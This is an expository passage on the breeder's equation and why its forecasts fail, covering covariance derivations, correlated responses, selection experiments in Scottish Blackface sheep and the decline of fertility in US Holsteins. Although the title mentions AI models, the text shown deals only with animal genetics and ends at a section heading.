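# Predictive failures of the breeder's equation, in wild animals, farm animals and open-weight AI models

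## The breeder's equation and what it assumes

The breeder's equation is a formula from quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as body weight or milk yield that vary by degrees and that many genes influence. It predicts how far the average of a trait will move in one generation when some individuals leave more offspring than others. Breeders of animals and plants have long used it to forecast the gain from choosing the best individuals as parents. Evolutionary biologists later took it to wild populations, where its forecasts often fail and sometimes have the wrong sign. The formula is short:

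R = h²S

R, the response to selection, is the change that selection causes in the population's average trait value from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the parents' average, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the whole population's average. h², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variance due to additive genetic differences, which are the ones parents reliably pass on.

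Weighting parents by their number of offspring when calculating S can substantially change the predicted response. Walsh and Lynch (2018) give an example in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter of their textbook on selection. The population has a mean of 30 and a heritability of 0.3, and the five parents have trait values of 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. Their unweighted mean is 37, so S is 7 and the predicted response is 2.1. But the two parents with the highest values have one and two offspring, while the two with the lowest have five each. Weighting by offspring lowers the parents' mean to 34.7, S to 4.7 and the predicted response to 1.4. The unweighted prediction is therefore about 50% too high.

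Only a fraction of S reaches the next generation because parents don't pass on everything that affects their own trait values. An animal may be heavy because of its genes, because it fed well, or because of a combination of genes that breaks up when it reproduces. Its breeding value is the part of its trait value that its genes pass on, on average, to its offspring. Heritability is the variance of breeding values across the population (the additive genetic variance, V_A) divided by the total variance of the trait, V_P. The heritability of litter size in pigs has stayed near 0.10 for decades, so a sow with an unusually large litter has daughters whose litters are only slightly larger than average.

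Walsh and Lynch credit Jay Lush, who taught animal breeding at Iowa State University from 1930 to 1966, with making the breeder's equation popular. They call its origin "somewhat unclear" and find elements of the formula in work that Karl Pearson published in 1903. Most authors trace the equation to Lush's book *Animal Breeding Plans* (1937), but Ollivier, a former student of Lush, reports in Lohmann Information's *Jay Lush* that the 1937 edition does not contain it and that Lush never used the name. The third edition, from 1945, gives the equation in words: the average improves by only a fraction of the selection differential, and that fraction is the additive genetic variance divided by the actual variance.

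### The covariance behind the equation

The derivation starts from a piece of arithmetic that needs no genetics. Let z be an individual's trait value and w its relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. Relative fitness therefore averages 1, and an individual without offspring has a w of 0. Multiplying each individual's z by its w and averaging gives the parents' average, weighted by offspring. Subtracting the population average gives S = E[zw] − E[z], where E stands for the average over everyone. Because E[w] is 1, this is the same as E[zw] − E[z]E[w], and that is the definition of a covariance:

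S = σ_P(z,w)

The subscript P stands for phenotype, the trait as an observer measures it. The result is the Robertson–Price identity, in which the change that selection causes in a quantity's mean equals that quantity's covariance with relative fitness. Alan Robertson, a geneticist in Edinburgh, came to it from a farming problem in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle* (1966). Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave it a more general form as part of a mathematical treatment of selection of any kind.

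The identity holds whatever the reason for the association between trait and fitness, and it holds for any quantity an individual has. One such quantity is the breeding value. Putting breeding values in the place of trait values gives the change in the average breeding value that selection causes, σ_A(z,w), which is the genetic covariance with fitness. Offspring receive, on average, the mean of their parents' breeding values, so the whole of this change reaches the next generation:

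R = σ_A(z,w)

Robertson's secondary theorem of natural selection gives the genetic response directly, without heritability or a selection differential, as the parents' average breeding value, weighted by number of offspring and measured from the population average. The breeder's equation estimates the same response indirectly. It estimates each parent's breeding value from its trait value, and the best linear estimate is h² times the parent's deviation from the population average. Averaging these estimates over all parents, with the same weighting, gives h²S.

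The guess is good on one condition. Among individuals with the same trait value, those that leave many offspring must not have systematically higher or lower breeding values than those that leave few. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, calls this the separation condition. It has a second form, easier to check against data. Setting σ_A(z,w) equal to h²S, writing h² as V_A/V_P and dividing both sides by V_A gives

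σ_A(z,w)/V_A = σ_P(z,w)/V_P

The right-hand side is the selection gradient, β, the slope of relative fitness on the trait. The left-hand side is the genetic gradient, the slope of relative fitness on the breeding value. For the breeder's equation to be correct, a kilogram of body weight that comes from an animal's genes must go with the same gain in offspring as a kilogram from any other source. This holds if the trait itself causes all of its association with fitness, since the extra weight then has the same effect on offspring whatever its source.

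Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020) call this "sole causality" in *The 'algebra of evolution'* and describe the trait as the only cause of variation in fitness. Read literally, that is stronger than necessary. Queller's more exact version does not require the trait to fully explain fitness. Accidents may largely determine which individuals breed, as long as they are unrelated to the trait and its breeding values. Equal gradients could also arise by coincidence if two disturbing influences cancelled out, so a match is evidence for causation but not proof.

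On a farm, the condition that the trait itself affects reproduction holds almost by construction, because a breeder who keeps only the heaviest animals makes weight the reason some reproduce and others do not. Such selection can also be very strong. If a trait follows a bell curve, keeping the top 5% gives a selection differential S of 2.06 standard deviations, and with a heritability of 0.25, two generations of this raise the average by about one standard deviation. In nature, nobody picks the parents by a single criterion, so a trait can be associated with breeding success for many reasons.

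### One selection differential, several responses

Suppose that body weight in a herd has a total variance V_P of 100 kg² (a standard deviation of 10 kg) and an additive genetic variance V_A of 30 kg², so its heritability is 0.3. A researcher weighs the animals, counts their offspring and finds a selection differential S of 5 kg. The breeder's equation predicts that mean body weight will rise by R = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 kg in the next generation.

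The breeder's equation gives the right answer if weight causes the difference in offspring. The selection gradient is then 5/100 = 0.05, the genetic gradient is the same, and the genetic covariance is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

Now suppose that weight has no effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. Half of the animals live on rich ground and half on poor ground. Those on rich ground are 8 kg heavier than average and leave 1.625 times the average number of offspring, while those on poor ground are 8 kg lighter and leave 0.375 times the average. The ground then accounts for 64 of the 100 units of variance in weight, breeding values for 30 and other accidents for the remaining 6. The selection differential is 8 × 0.625 = 5 kg, as before, and the heritability is still 0.3. But animals with high and low breeding values are equally common on both kinds of ground, so the genetic covariance with fitness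 is zero. If the offspring scatter at random over the two kinds of ground, the next generation has the same average weight as this one, so R is 0. The association between weight and fitness here is an environmental covariance, meaning that it is produced by surroundings that affect both and that offspring do not inherit.

Nothing in the weights and offspring counts alone gives the difference away. The same S of 5 can hide other mixtures too:

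| Inherited part of the covariance | Non-inherited part | S | Breeder's equation | Genetic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| −1 | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | −1 |

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know which animals are related and how closely. The usual tool is the animal model, a statistical model that uses a pedigree to separate genetic from environmental variation. Animal breeders developed it to rank individual animals by breeding value, and they now rely on such rankings more than on the breeder's equation. Relatives share a known fraction of their genes, so if half-siblings raised in different places resemble each other more than unrelated animals do, the excess resemblance measures V_A. Fitting the trait and relative fitness in one model shows whether relatives of heavy animals also leave more offspring,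 which gives a direct estimate of σ_A(z,w).

Fitting such a model takes a lot of data and computing time. For superb fairy-wrens, a small Australian songbird, Hajduk and colleagues used 3,808 nestlings and a pedigree of up to 13 generations, and the main run took three weeks on a central mainframe. Heavier nestlings survived better (a standardised gradient of 0.108), while the genetic gradient was −0.025. Even with this much data, the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two gradients just overlapped zero.

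The secondary theorem needs a lot of data, and it predicts the response without explaining it. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution* that a genetic covariance with fitness may come from selection on another trait that shares genes with the one of interest, or from drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs without selection. The breeder's equation separates selection from inheritance, which has been much of its appeal. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, describes how a 1983 paper by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold set off decades of field studies on this basis, because ecologists could measure selection on wild animals without knowing the trait's genetics. The two approaches answer somewhat different questions, and Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) recommend applying both to the same data.

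### Several traits at once

Selection seldom acts on one trait alone, and traits share genes. The multivariate form of the equation, which Lande introduced in 1979, deals with this:

Δz̄ = Gβ = GP⁻¹S

Here Δz̄ is the list of changes in the trait averages and S the list of selection differentials. P is the table of variances and covariances among the traits as measured, and G is the corresponding table for breeding values. Multiplying S by the inverse of P turns the selection differentials into selection gradients. Each gradient is now the effect of one trait on fitness with the other measured traits held constant, so a trait that merely accompanies a useful one no longer gets credit for it. Multiplying by G then converts selection into response. For two traits the first line reads

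R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

where G₁₁ is the additive genetic variance of trait 1 and G₁₂ the covariance between the breeding values of the two traits. The second term is the correlated response, the change in one trait caused by selection on another that shares genes with it.

That term can reverse the predicted direction of change. For example, two traits might each have a total variance of 100 and an additive genetic variance of 30, with no correlation between their measured values. Genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other, giving a genetic covariance of −20, but growing conditions affect both traits in the same direction and hide this. Selection favours higher values of both, with gradients of 0.05 and 0.10. The selection differentials are then 5 and 10, and the single-trait equation predicts gains of 1.5 and 3. The multivariate equation gives 30 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.10 = −0.5 for trait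 1 and 30 × 0.10 − 20 × 0.05 = 2 for trait 2. Trait 1 declines despite upward selection on it because the stronger selection on trait 2 lowers it through the negative genetic covariance.

Adding traits improves the forecast only if they are the right ones. Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson (2010), in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies*, stress that the multivariate prediction is valid only if the analysis includes every correlated trait that affects fitness. Omitting an environmental factor, such as food supply or temperature, also biases the gradients if that factor affects both a measured trait and fitness. In the herd on two kinds of ground, adding height and horn length to the analysis would not help, but adding the type of ground would. Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson judge that field studies are likely to violate the requirement seriously, so they prefer the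 Robertson–Price identity for wild populations. Their judgement is hard to dispute, because an investigator can show that a particular factor matters but has no way to show that every relevant factor has been included.

### The change between parent and offspring

Everything so far concerns the sorting of parents. Offspring can also differ from their parents for reasons that have nothing to do with which parents bred, and the full Price equation has a second term for this:

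Δz̄ = σ_P(z,w) + E(wΔz)

Δz̄ is now the total change in the average trait value, from any cause. The first term is S. In the second, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait value and the average of its offspring, and the term is the average of Δz over parents, weighted by their relative fitness. The equation is an identity, so it is always true.

For trait values as measured, the second term is nearly always large. In the herd where weight causally affects fitness, S is 5 and the response is 1.5, so the second term must be −3.5, because offspring fall back towards the average. The breeder's equation accounts for this whole loss through the heritability. Using breeding values instead of measured values removes the loss from the second term, since breeding values are by definition what parents pass on. The remainder is usually small enough to ignore.

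The second term can be large. If a dry year makes every young animal 2 kg lighter than it would have been, the term becomes −5.5 and the average falls by half a kilogram, although the genetic response is still +1.5. Mutation also contributes to the term, as do shifts in gene frequency that change a gene's effect. Genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from, is a more unusual case. Santure and Spencer (2011), in *Quantitative Genetics of Genomic Imprinting*, work through the algebra for a single gene and conclude that the breeder's equation cannot predict the response of an imprinted trait.

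Offspring can also inherit things other than genes. If calves in the earlier example stay on the ground where their mothers and fathers lived, and crowding does not spoil the ground, the herd's average weight rises by the full 5 kg in one generation with no genetic change. The Price equation covers this case unchanged, because it makes no assumption about how offspring come to resemble their parents, or even that there are offspring. Price gave the example of students whose chance of passing a course varies with their IQ. If IQ changes little during the course, the covariance term alone describes how selection shifts the average IQ.

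A clone passes on its entire genome, including gene combinations that sexual reproduction would break up. For clones, the breeder's equation therefore replaces h² with the share of variance due to all genetic differences, which is at least as large. The first generation's response to selection is then at least as large as it would be with sexual reproduction. Walsh and Lynch add that the response soon stalls, because selection among clones quickly uses up the variation and only mutation replaces it.

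Even in the ordinary sexual case, the equation forecasts only a single generation. Selection changes gene frequencies and the way genes combine, which alters the heritability needed for the next forecast, usually lowering it if selection continues in one direction. Queller notes that one cannot simply feed the result back into the equation and repeat. The equation also assumes a straight-line relation between the trait values of parents and offspring. Normally distributed breeding values would guarantee one, but as *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* observes, selecting parents distorts that distribution. The distortion may matter little when a trait depends on very many genes of small effect, but it can matter more when there are few genes.

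A single heritability may not apply to both sexes. Walsh and Lynch use estimates for bristle number in fruit flies in which sons resemble their fathers far less than daughters do, with regression slopes of 0.13 and 0.40. If the selected fathers have two bristles more than average and the selected mothers one fewer, daughters are expected to gain 0.48 bristles and sons to lose 0.13, so each sex changes in the opposite direction to the selection on it.

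### How a prediction misses

A forecast may get the direction of change right but the size wrong. When an environmental covariance accounts for part of the association between trait and fitness, it inflates S, and the population changes less than predicted. Leaving parents unweighted has the same effect, as in the example of the five parents. The forecast can also be too small when the environment works against the trait's own effect on fitness.

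Predicting the wrong sign is a more serious error, since anyone acting on the forecast would make things worse. It happens when another influence outweighs the direct effect of selection, as with the two traits above. Walsh and Lynch list other conditions that can reverse a response, including lasting effects of mothers on their young, effects of group members on one another, and genotypes that react differently to different environments.

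A correct genetic forecast can also look wrong. In the dry year the herd's breeding values rose by 1.5 kg, as predicted, but its average measured weight fell by half a kilogram. *Evolution of quantitative traits in the wild*, a review of field studies, lists this among the main ways in which ecology confounds the equation. It discusses environmental covariance, fluctuating conditions and counter-gradient variation, in which genetic and environmental effects act in opposite directions and leave little visible difference. The mistake here was to compare R with the change in the observed average, which is valid only if the environment stayed the same or the analysis allowed for its change.

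Finally, the single-trait equation can accurately forecast the selected trait's response, but it does not predict changes in other traits. A breeder who selects on that trait alone can hit the target year after year while a genetically correlated trait deteriorates, and comparing the predicted and observed responses will not reveal the problem.

The most common puzzle in field studies is stasis, in which a trait that is heritable and appears to be under selection shows no lasting change. Stasis would occur if the covariance between the trait and fitness were entirely environmental, or if worsening conditions kept offsetting a genetic gain. It can also occur when every forecast is correct, if selection changes direction from year to year and the responses nearly cancel out.

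## Laboratory and farm experiments: how often the prediction holds

The equation's main condition holds when a breeder chooses parents by a single trait, unless the animals affect one another's performance, as hens sharing a cage can. The open question is whether a heritability estimated from relatives in one generation predicts the trait's average in the next.

Selection experiments test the breeder's equation by comparing two estimates of heritability. The first comes from family resemblance before selection starts. The covariance between half-siblings with the same father is a quarter of V_A, so four times the variance between fathers' families, divided by the total variance, gives h². The second is the realised heritability, the response R divided by the selection differential S, which researchers can calculate only after the selected parents have had offspring. In experiments lasting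 several generations, they usually estimate it as the slope of cumulative response on cumulative selection differential. If the equation holds, that slope should be close to the estimate from relatives.

### Separating the response from the environment

R is hard to measure because conditions change between generations. In *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* (2023), a selection experiment on thale cress, the number of branches varied with the season even though the plants grew in a glasshouse. Experimenters therefore keep a control line, whose parents they choose at random, under the same conditions as the selected line. Any change the two lines share is environmental, and the difference between the lines estimates the genetic response.

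*Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* (Hill, 2008) describes trials that separated the effects of breeding and diet in broiler chickens. The trials compared commercial birds of 2001 with a control strain unselected since 1957, using both modern and 1957 diets. At 42 days, modern males weighed 2,903 g on the modern diet and 2,271 g on the 1957 diet. Males of the old strain weighed 641 g on the modern diet and 591 g on the 1957 diet. Hill attributes about 80% of the improvement in growth to genetic change.

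Natural selection may slowly alter an unselected control flock, and a small flock also changes genetically by chance. Many experimenters instead select two lines in opposite directions and measure the gap between them. For the same number of animals, this gap is about twice that between one selected line and a control, and a bad year affects both lines alike. But the gap alone cannot show whether both lines moved equally far. A rise of 1 cm in one line and a fall of 3 cm in the other give the same gap as a change of 2 cm each way.

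### Scottish Blackface sheep, 1956–1974

One of the largest experiments on farm animals was set up explicitly to check the theory. The Animal Breeding Research Organisation in Edinburgh assembled about 1,600 Scottish Blackface ewes on a hill farm in the Tweed valley and later divided them into lines, including one selected for long cannon bones (in the lower leg), one for short, and a control. Each of these three lines had about 270 ewes and used 10 new rams a year. Atkins (1984) analysed the records from about eight generations in *The Estimation of Responses to Selection in Hill Sheep*.

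The staff measured each lamb at eight weeks and selected on bone length minus 0.176 cm for every kilogram of body weight above 13.6 kg. They adjusted for weight to avoid simply choosing heavy lambs. Almost all the selection was among the rams, of which they kept about a tenth.

The adjustment also made heritability easier to estimate. Blackface ewes stay on one part of the hill for life and their daughters settle nearby, so mothers and lambs share grazing and shelter as well as genes. In the control line, the estimated heritability of body weight was 0.37 when lambs were compared with their mothers, but 0.08 when they were compared with half-siblings by the same father. For the index, the two methods gave 0.57 and 0.52, because subtracting the effect of weight had removed most of the effect of the mothers' milk and the ground they shared with their lambs.

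By the end, the long and short lines differed by 2.29 cm, almost six standard deviations and 22% of the control average. The slope of response on selection was 0.49. To slow inbreeding, the staff had limited the number of rams from any one family, so they had not selected purely on each ram's own measurement. Correcting for this gave a realised heritability of 0.52 (standard error 0.02), compared with an estimate of 0.56 (standard error 0.04) from the unselected sheep. The lines showed no sign of unequal response in the index, though selection for longer bones also brought larger litters and poorer survival among adult ewes.

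An earlier analysis of the same flock had found a slope of only 0.42 because, according to Atkins, it added up the selection differentials incorrectly.

### The Bulmer effect

The small gap between 0.52 and 0.56 has an explanation that theory supplies in advance. Rams that have all passed the same cut-off have more similar breeding values than rams in general, so their families differ less from one another. M. G. Bulmer worked out the size of this loss in the 1970s. If a trait depends on very many genes of small effect and selection is equally strong in both sexes, the additive variance changes as follows:

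V_A(t+1) = ½ V_A(t) [1 − h²(t) k] + ½ V_A(0)

V_A(t) is the additive variance in generation t, and V_A(0) is its value before selection began. The number k depends on how strict the selection is, and is 0.83 when the top 10% become parents. The first term is the variance between families, which selection reduces. The second term is the variance within families, which comes from the reshuffling of each parent's genes and doesn't change with selection among parents.

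If a breeder keeps the top 10% of rams and chooses ewes at random, roughly as in the Blackface flock, only half of k applies. A heritability of 0.56 then falls to 0.53 after one round of selection and 0.52 after two, and settles at 0.51. Using the selection that the flock had actually experienced, Atkins calculated that a realised heritability of 0.52 implied a starting value of 0.57, almost exactly the 0.56 estimated from relatives. The theory also implied that the total variance of the index would fall by 10%, and it fell by 9% in one line and 11% in the other.

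The Bulmer effect is a reversible drop in genetic variance caused by selection. Among selected parents, favourable variants of one gene tend to occur with unfavourable variants of another, and their effects partly cancel. If selection stops, random mating gradually breaks up these combinations and the variance returns.

A later reanalysis suggests somewhat weaker agreement. Thompson and Atkins (1994), in *Sources of information for estimating heritability from selection experiments*, fitted an animal model to the same sheep and estimated the starting heritability separately from two kinds of evidence. The divergence between the long and short lines implied 0.57, as before, while resemblance among relatives within the three lines implied 0.64 to 0.70. A forecast from the within-line figures would have overshot the response by 12% to 22%, which is still good by the standards of field studies.

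### Agreement across experiments

The Blackface experiment was an unusually favourable test, because its planners chose traits with high heritability that they could measure accurately in young animals. Other sheep experiments that Atkins reviewed gave more mixed results. The table shows some of them, with standard errors.

| Trait and breed | Years | Heritability from relatives | Realised heritability |
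|---|---|---|---|
| Fleece weight, Australian Merino | 14 | 0.47 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Fleece weight, New Zealand Romney | 21 | 0.31 ± 0.16 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Skin wrinkle, Australian Merino | 19 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.36 ± 0.04 |
| Wool crimp, Australian Merino | 14 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.03 |
| Weaning weight, Australian Merino | 10 | 0.18 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Weaning weight, Cheviot | 9 | 0.19 ± 0.09 | 0.24 ± 0.11 |

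Only Merino fleece weight has a gap larger than twice its standard error. Nutrition may explain this gap, because the advantage of selected sheep over unselected ones grew with the amount of feed. For weaning weight, the realised value is higher than the estimate from relatives, probably because a lamb's weight also depends on its mother's milk. Comparing half-siblings that share a father misses the genes for milk, but selecting heavy lambs favours those genes. Researchers who swapped lambs between mothers concluded that about half of the Merino response came from the mothers' milk.

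The broadest survey, however, found no strong agreement between realised heritabilities and those estimated from relatives. This was Sheridan's 1988 review of experiments in all animal species, as recounted by Thompson and Atkins. James replied in 1990 that sampling error seemed to be a major cause of the discrepancies. This is plausible, because both estimates are often imprecise and published standard errors were often too small. Many analyses understated the errors by treating successive generations as independent measurements, even though drift carries over from one generation to the next.

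Results from small experiments can be erratic. In *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* (2021), researchers selected wasps for the rate at which they kill the fruit flies they attack. Realised heritability varied between 0 and 0.31 from one generation to the next, and only one replicate line ever had a value clearly above zero.

Sampling error cannot explain all of the difference between the two figures. Thompson and Atkins point out that they should not match exactly even in a perfect experiment, because the realised value describes a population several generations after the one in which the relatives were measured, and selection and inbreeding lower it over that time. The published record may not be a fair sample either. Atkins estimated that researchers had started from 30 to 60 or more selection experiments in sheep and noted that many had never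 reported results. If disappointing experiments were less likely to be published, the equation's record looks better than it is.

### Unequal responses up and down

The breeder's equation predicts equal and opposite responses to equal selection in opposite directions. A. F. Purser selected lines of Welsh Mountain sheep for high and low birthcoat scores, which grade the coat at birth, and their responses departed sharply from this prediction. Realised heritability reached 0.9 when a line's average was near the middle of the score's fixed range, but fell towards zero near either end. Most lambs near the ends had similar scores, and few could score further in the selected direction.

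Litter size has a similar lower limit. In two experiments, sheep selected for larger litters responded, but sheep selected for smaller litters hardly did, because they were already close to that limit. In cases like these, a single heritability estimate applies only at the population's current position on the scale, and a forecast for selection in one direction is a poor guide to the other.

### Why forecasts wear out

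Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, writes that the starting variances usually suffice to predict the response for a few generations but "essentially lack any predictive power" for the long-term response. The Bulmer effect contributes little to this failure because it soon levels off and a breeder can calculate it.

The larger part comes from changing gene frequencies. A gene contributes most to the variance when both of its variants are common, and little once selection has made the favourable one nearly universal. This happens slowly when thousands of genes each have a tiny effect, but a single gene of large effect can make the forecast fail within a few generations. Atkins describes two Merino lines selected for larger litters. One responded at about the expected rate, while the other, the Booroola flock, responded at least five times faster. Later work pointed to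 a single gene of large effect that was probably spreading through the flock.

Small populations also lose variation by chance. This drift removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of the additive variance each generation, where Nₑ, the effective population size, is 4 × males × females ÷ (males + females) under random mating. A herd of 20 males and 200 females has an Nₑ of only about 73 because it has so few sires, so it loses variation faster than its headcount of 220 suggests. The loss is 0.7% per generation, or 13% over 20 generations.

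Selected lines of mice can lose genetic variance at different speeds. *On the use of animal models in the analysis of selection experiments* (Ollivier, 1999) discusses a line selected for food intake over 23 generations. By the eighth generation, its genetic variance had fallen markedly, and by more than selection and inbreeding should cause in a trait affected by very many genes of small effect. In another mouse experiment of similar length, the heritability estimated from the whole experiment was very close to the estimate from the first seven generations, and the predicted divergence agreed well with the observed divergence.

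Gene interactions make long-term forecasts even harder. *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture for the simulation* (Onabanjo, Meuwissen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a pig-breeding scheme under six assumptions about how genes produce a trait. Three were standard models, one with purely additive effects and two that added dominance and interactions between pairs of genes. The others were neural networks of increasing size, trained to predict feed efficiency from the genes of real boars. In each generation, the best 20 males and 200 females produced 2,000 offspring. The table shows the additive variance left after 20 generations, as a percentage of its starting value.

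| Genetic model | Selection on predicted breeding values | Parents chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects only | 61 | 89 |
| With dominance and one kind of interaction | 60 | 88 |
| With dominance and all pairwise interactions | 55 | 92 |
| Small network | 1 | 75 |
| Medium network | 98 | 74 |
| Large network | 297 | 94 |

The small network appears to have relied on a few genes of large effect. Selection fixed them, and nearly all the variance was gone by the fifth generation. In the large network, the additive variance roughly tripled. Interactions between genes can cause such a rise. Suppose one variant improves feed efficiency only in pigs that also carry a second variant. While the second is rare, the first makes almost no difference on average and adds little to V_A. As selection makes the second common, the first starts to matter across the herd, and selection can act on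 it. The standard models with interactions showed no such increase, probably because the interactions accounted for too little of the variance at the start.

Onabanjo and colleagues trained all three networks on the same boars and scaled them to the same total genetic variance at the start, but the networks' long-run behaviour still ranged from collapse to a threefold increase. The researchers question whether so large an increase is biologically realistic, and the simulation left out almost all environmental variation, which is large in real pigs. In a 40-generation run, the large network's additive variance fell after generation 20 but stayed above its starting level, and its total response overtook the medium network's.

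Real populations have often kept responding to selection for longer than the standard simulations predict. Maize selected for oil and protein content in Illinois still had genetic variation after 100 generations. In Hill's comparison of broilers, body weight was still rising by more than 2% of the average per year in the 1990s, after more than three decades of selection.

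## Dairy cattle: milk yield rose and fertility fell

Selection for long bones in the Blackface flock reduced survival among adult ewes, which no forecast of bone length could have predicted. The same problem occurred on a national scale in US dairy cattle. Holsteins make up about four-fifths of the US dairy herd, and their average yearly milk yield rose almost linearly between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, an increase of 79%. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that over the same years the cows came to need about 30 days longer to conceive, although nobody had selected for that.

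### Genetic correlation and the correlated response

Two traits are genetically correlated when animals with high breeding values for one tend to have high (or low) breeding values for the other. The genetic correlation, r_A, is the covariance between the two sets of breeding values divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1. It can arise because a single gene affects both traits (pleiotropy), or because variants that affect different traits lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. Recombination during reproduction can gradually separate neighboring variants, but it cannot separate the two effects of a single gene.

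When breeders select on trait X alone, the expected change in trait Y in one generation is

CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_A · σ_P(Y)

CR_Y is the correlated response in Y. The selection intensity, i, is the selection differential for X divided by σ_P(X), the standard deviation of X as measured. h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_P(Y) is the standard deviation of Y as measured. The formula is equivalent to the term G₁₂β₁ of the multivariate equation, because G₁₂ is r_A h_X σ_P(X) h_Y σ_P(Y) and β₁ is i/σ_P(X), so σ_P(X) cancels when they are multiplied.

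VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004) supply real values in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*. Among about a million Holsteins born from 1992 to 1994, the heritability of first-lactation milk yield was 0.264. The heritability of days open, the number of days from calving to the next conception, was 0.037, and the genetic correlation between the two was 0.38. Later records give a standard deviation of about 75 days for a nearly equivalent interval. If the selected parents average one standard deviation above the herd for milk, i is 1 and

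CR = 1 × 0.514 × 0.192 × 0.38 × 75 ≈ 2.8 days

The single-trait breeder's equation forecasts an increase in days open of only 0.3 days, about a ninth of the correlated response. The measured correlation between milk yield and days open is 0.11, so cows one standard deviation above average for milk stay open about 0.11 × 75 = 8 days longer than average, and the equation multiplies those 8 days by the heritability of 0.037. The separation condition fails because the breeder chose these cows for milk, and their breeding values for days open are considerably worse than expected from their own records.

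A heritability below 4% does not protect fertility against unwanted genetic change. It is low because feeding, weather, luck and the farmer's decisions cause so much variation, and the genetic standard deviation is still about 14 days. Breeders also select mainly among bulls, which they judge by their daughters' milk. The accuracy of that judgement replaces h_X and approaches 1 with enough daughters. For the same selection intensity, an accuracy near 1 nearly doubles both the gain in milk and the harm to fertility.

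The forecast depends on a good estimate of r_A, which requires a large number of records. The dairy industry has them, but in studies of wild animals, errors in such estimates can affect the whole multivariate forecast.

### The Holstein record

The official US measure of fertility is daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle. VanRaden and colleagues calculated it as 0.25 × (233 − days open), so each additional percentage point corresponds to four fewer days open.

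In *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*, Guinan (2021) averaged the predicted breeding values of Holsteins by year of birth, setting cows born in 2015 at zero. The average for milk rose from −2,721 kg for bulls born in 1975 to +811 kg for bulls born in 2017. The average for daughter pregnancy rate fell from 15.54 points for cows born in 1975 to 0.25 for cows born in 2010. For bulls, it fell by 13.55 points between those born in 1975 and those born in 2008.

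Genetics also accounted for most of the gain in production. In *Impact on U.S. Dairy*, the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which calculates the US evaluations, attributes 62% of the increase in Holstein fat and protein yield from 1970 to 2020 to genetics. The share ranged from 41% in the 1990s to 79% in each of the two decades after 2000. For protein alone, Cole's *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* attributes 60% of the gain since 1970 and 67% of the gain since 2009 to genetics.

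Freeman warned in 1986 that successful selection for production might depress reproduction until breeders had to select for reproduction as well (quoted by VanRaden and colleagues). Freeman also wondered whether new reproductive techniques would make this unnecessary. They did not, yet the United States began its national evaluation of cow fertility only in 2003, when at least 13 other countries already had one. The low heritability of fertility had discouraged routine evaluation.

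### Genes or management

Feeding, housing and breeding practice all changed during those decades, so a falling national average for fertility doesn't by itself show a genetic cause. The best evidence comes from an experiment at the University of Minnesota, which since 1964 has kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same management as a line selected for high milk yield. Ma and colleagues report that milk yield and pregnancy rate stayed level in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. Genetic drift is unlikely to have reproduced that trend by chance.

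The experiment shows that selection for milk lowered fertility, but not how much of the national decline came from selection. The Canadian Dairy Network estimated in the mid-2000s that the genetic decline in one measure, the share of cows not needing another insemination within 56 days, was about a tenth of a percentage point a year. That was almost half of the decline observed in Canada.

Those who emphasise management point to the cow's body condition. After calving, a high-yielding cow uses more energy for milk than she gets from feed, so she loses weight. According to eXtension's *Impact of Genetic Selection on Female Fertility*, a review for the dairy industry, poor body condition appears to impair fertility more than high yield does, and it affects conception, embryo survival and whether cows come into heat. This is compatible with the Minnesota result. If genes for more milk reduce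 fertility by depleting the cow's reserves, better feeding could prevent part of the loss, but a comparison under a single feeding regime could not measure how much.

Farmers also influence days open directly, because they decide how long to wait after calving before inseminating a cow. VanRaden and colleagues note that this waiting period would not affect the evaluations unless it differed among cows in the same herd and season. It would differ if a farmer deliberately waited longer with the best milkers, and genes that raise milk yield would then appear to reduce fertility. The risk is not negligible, since the heritability of days to first insemination was 0.066, compared with 0.018 for the number of inseminations a cow needed.

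The US evaluations had a related fault. The old formula assumed that every herd waited 50 days after calving to breed its cows. Since August 2026, the evaluations have used a separate waiting period for each herd and year, and for first and later lactations. According to the notes to CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluations*, the old model attributed some effects of management to genetics, which made fertility trends look flat or even declining. CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) reports that the estimated heritability of daughter pregnancy rate rose from 1.4% to 2.9%.

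Guinan's figures come from the old model. At four days per point, the genetic loss among cows born between 1975 and 2010 would be about 61 days, twice the 30 days that Ma and colleagues give for a similar period. Better management may have offset half of the genetic loss, or the model may have exaggerated the loss. Given the revision, some exaggeration is likely, but CDCB describes the revision mainly as a correction for changes in the last 20 to 25 years, and most of the decline came earlier.

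### A deletion that raises milk yield and kills embryos

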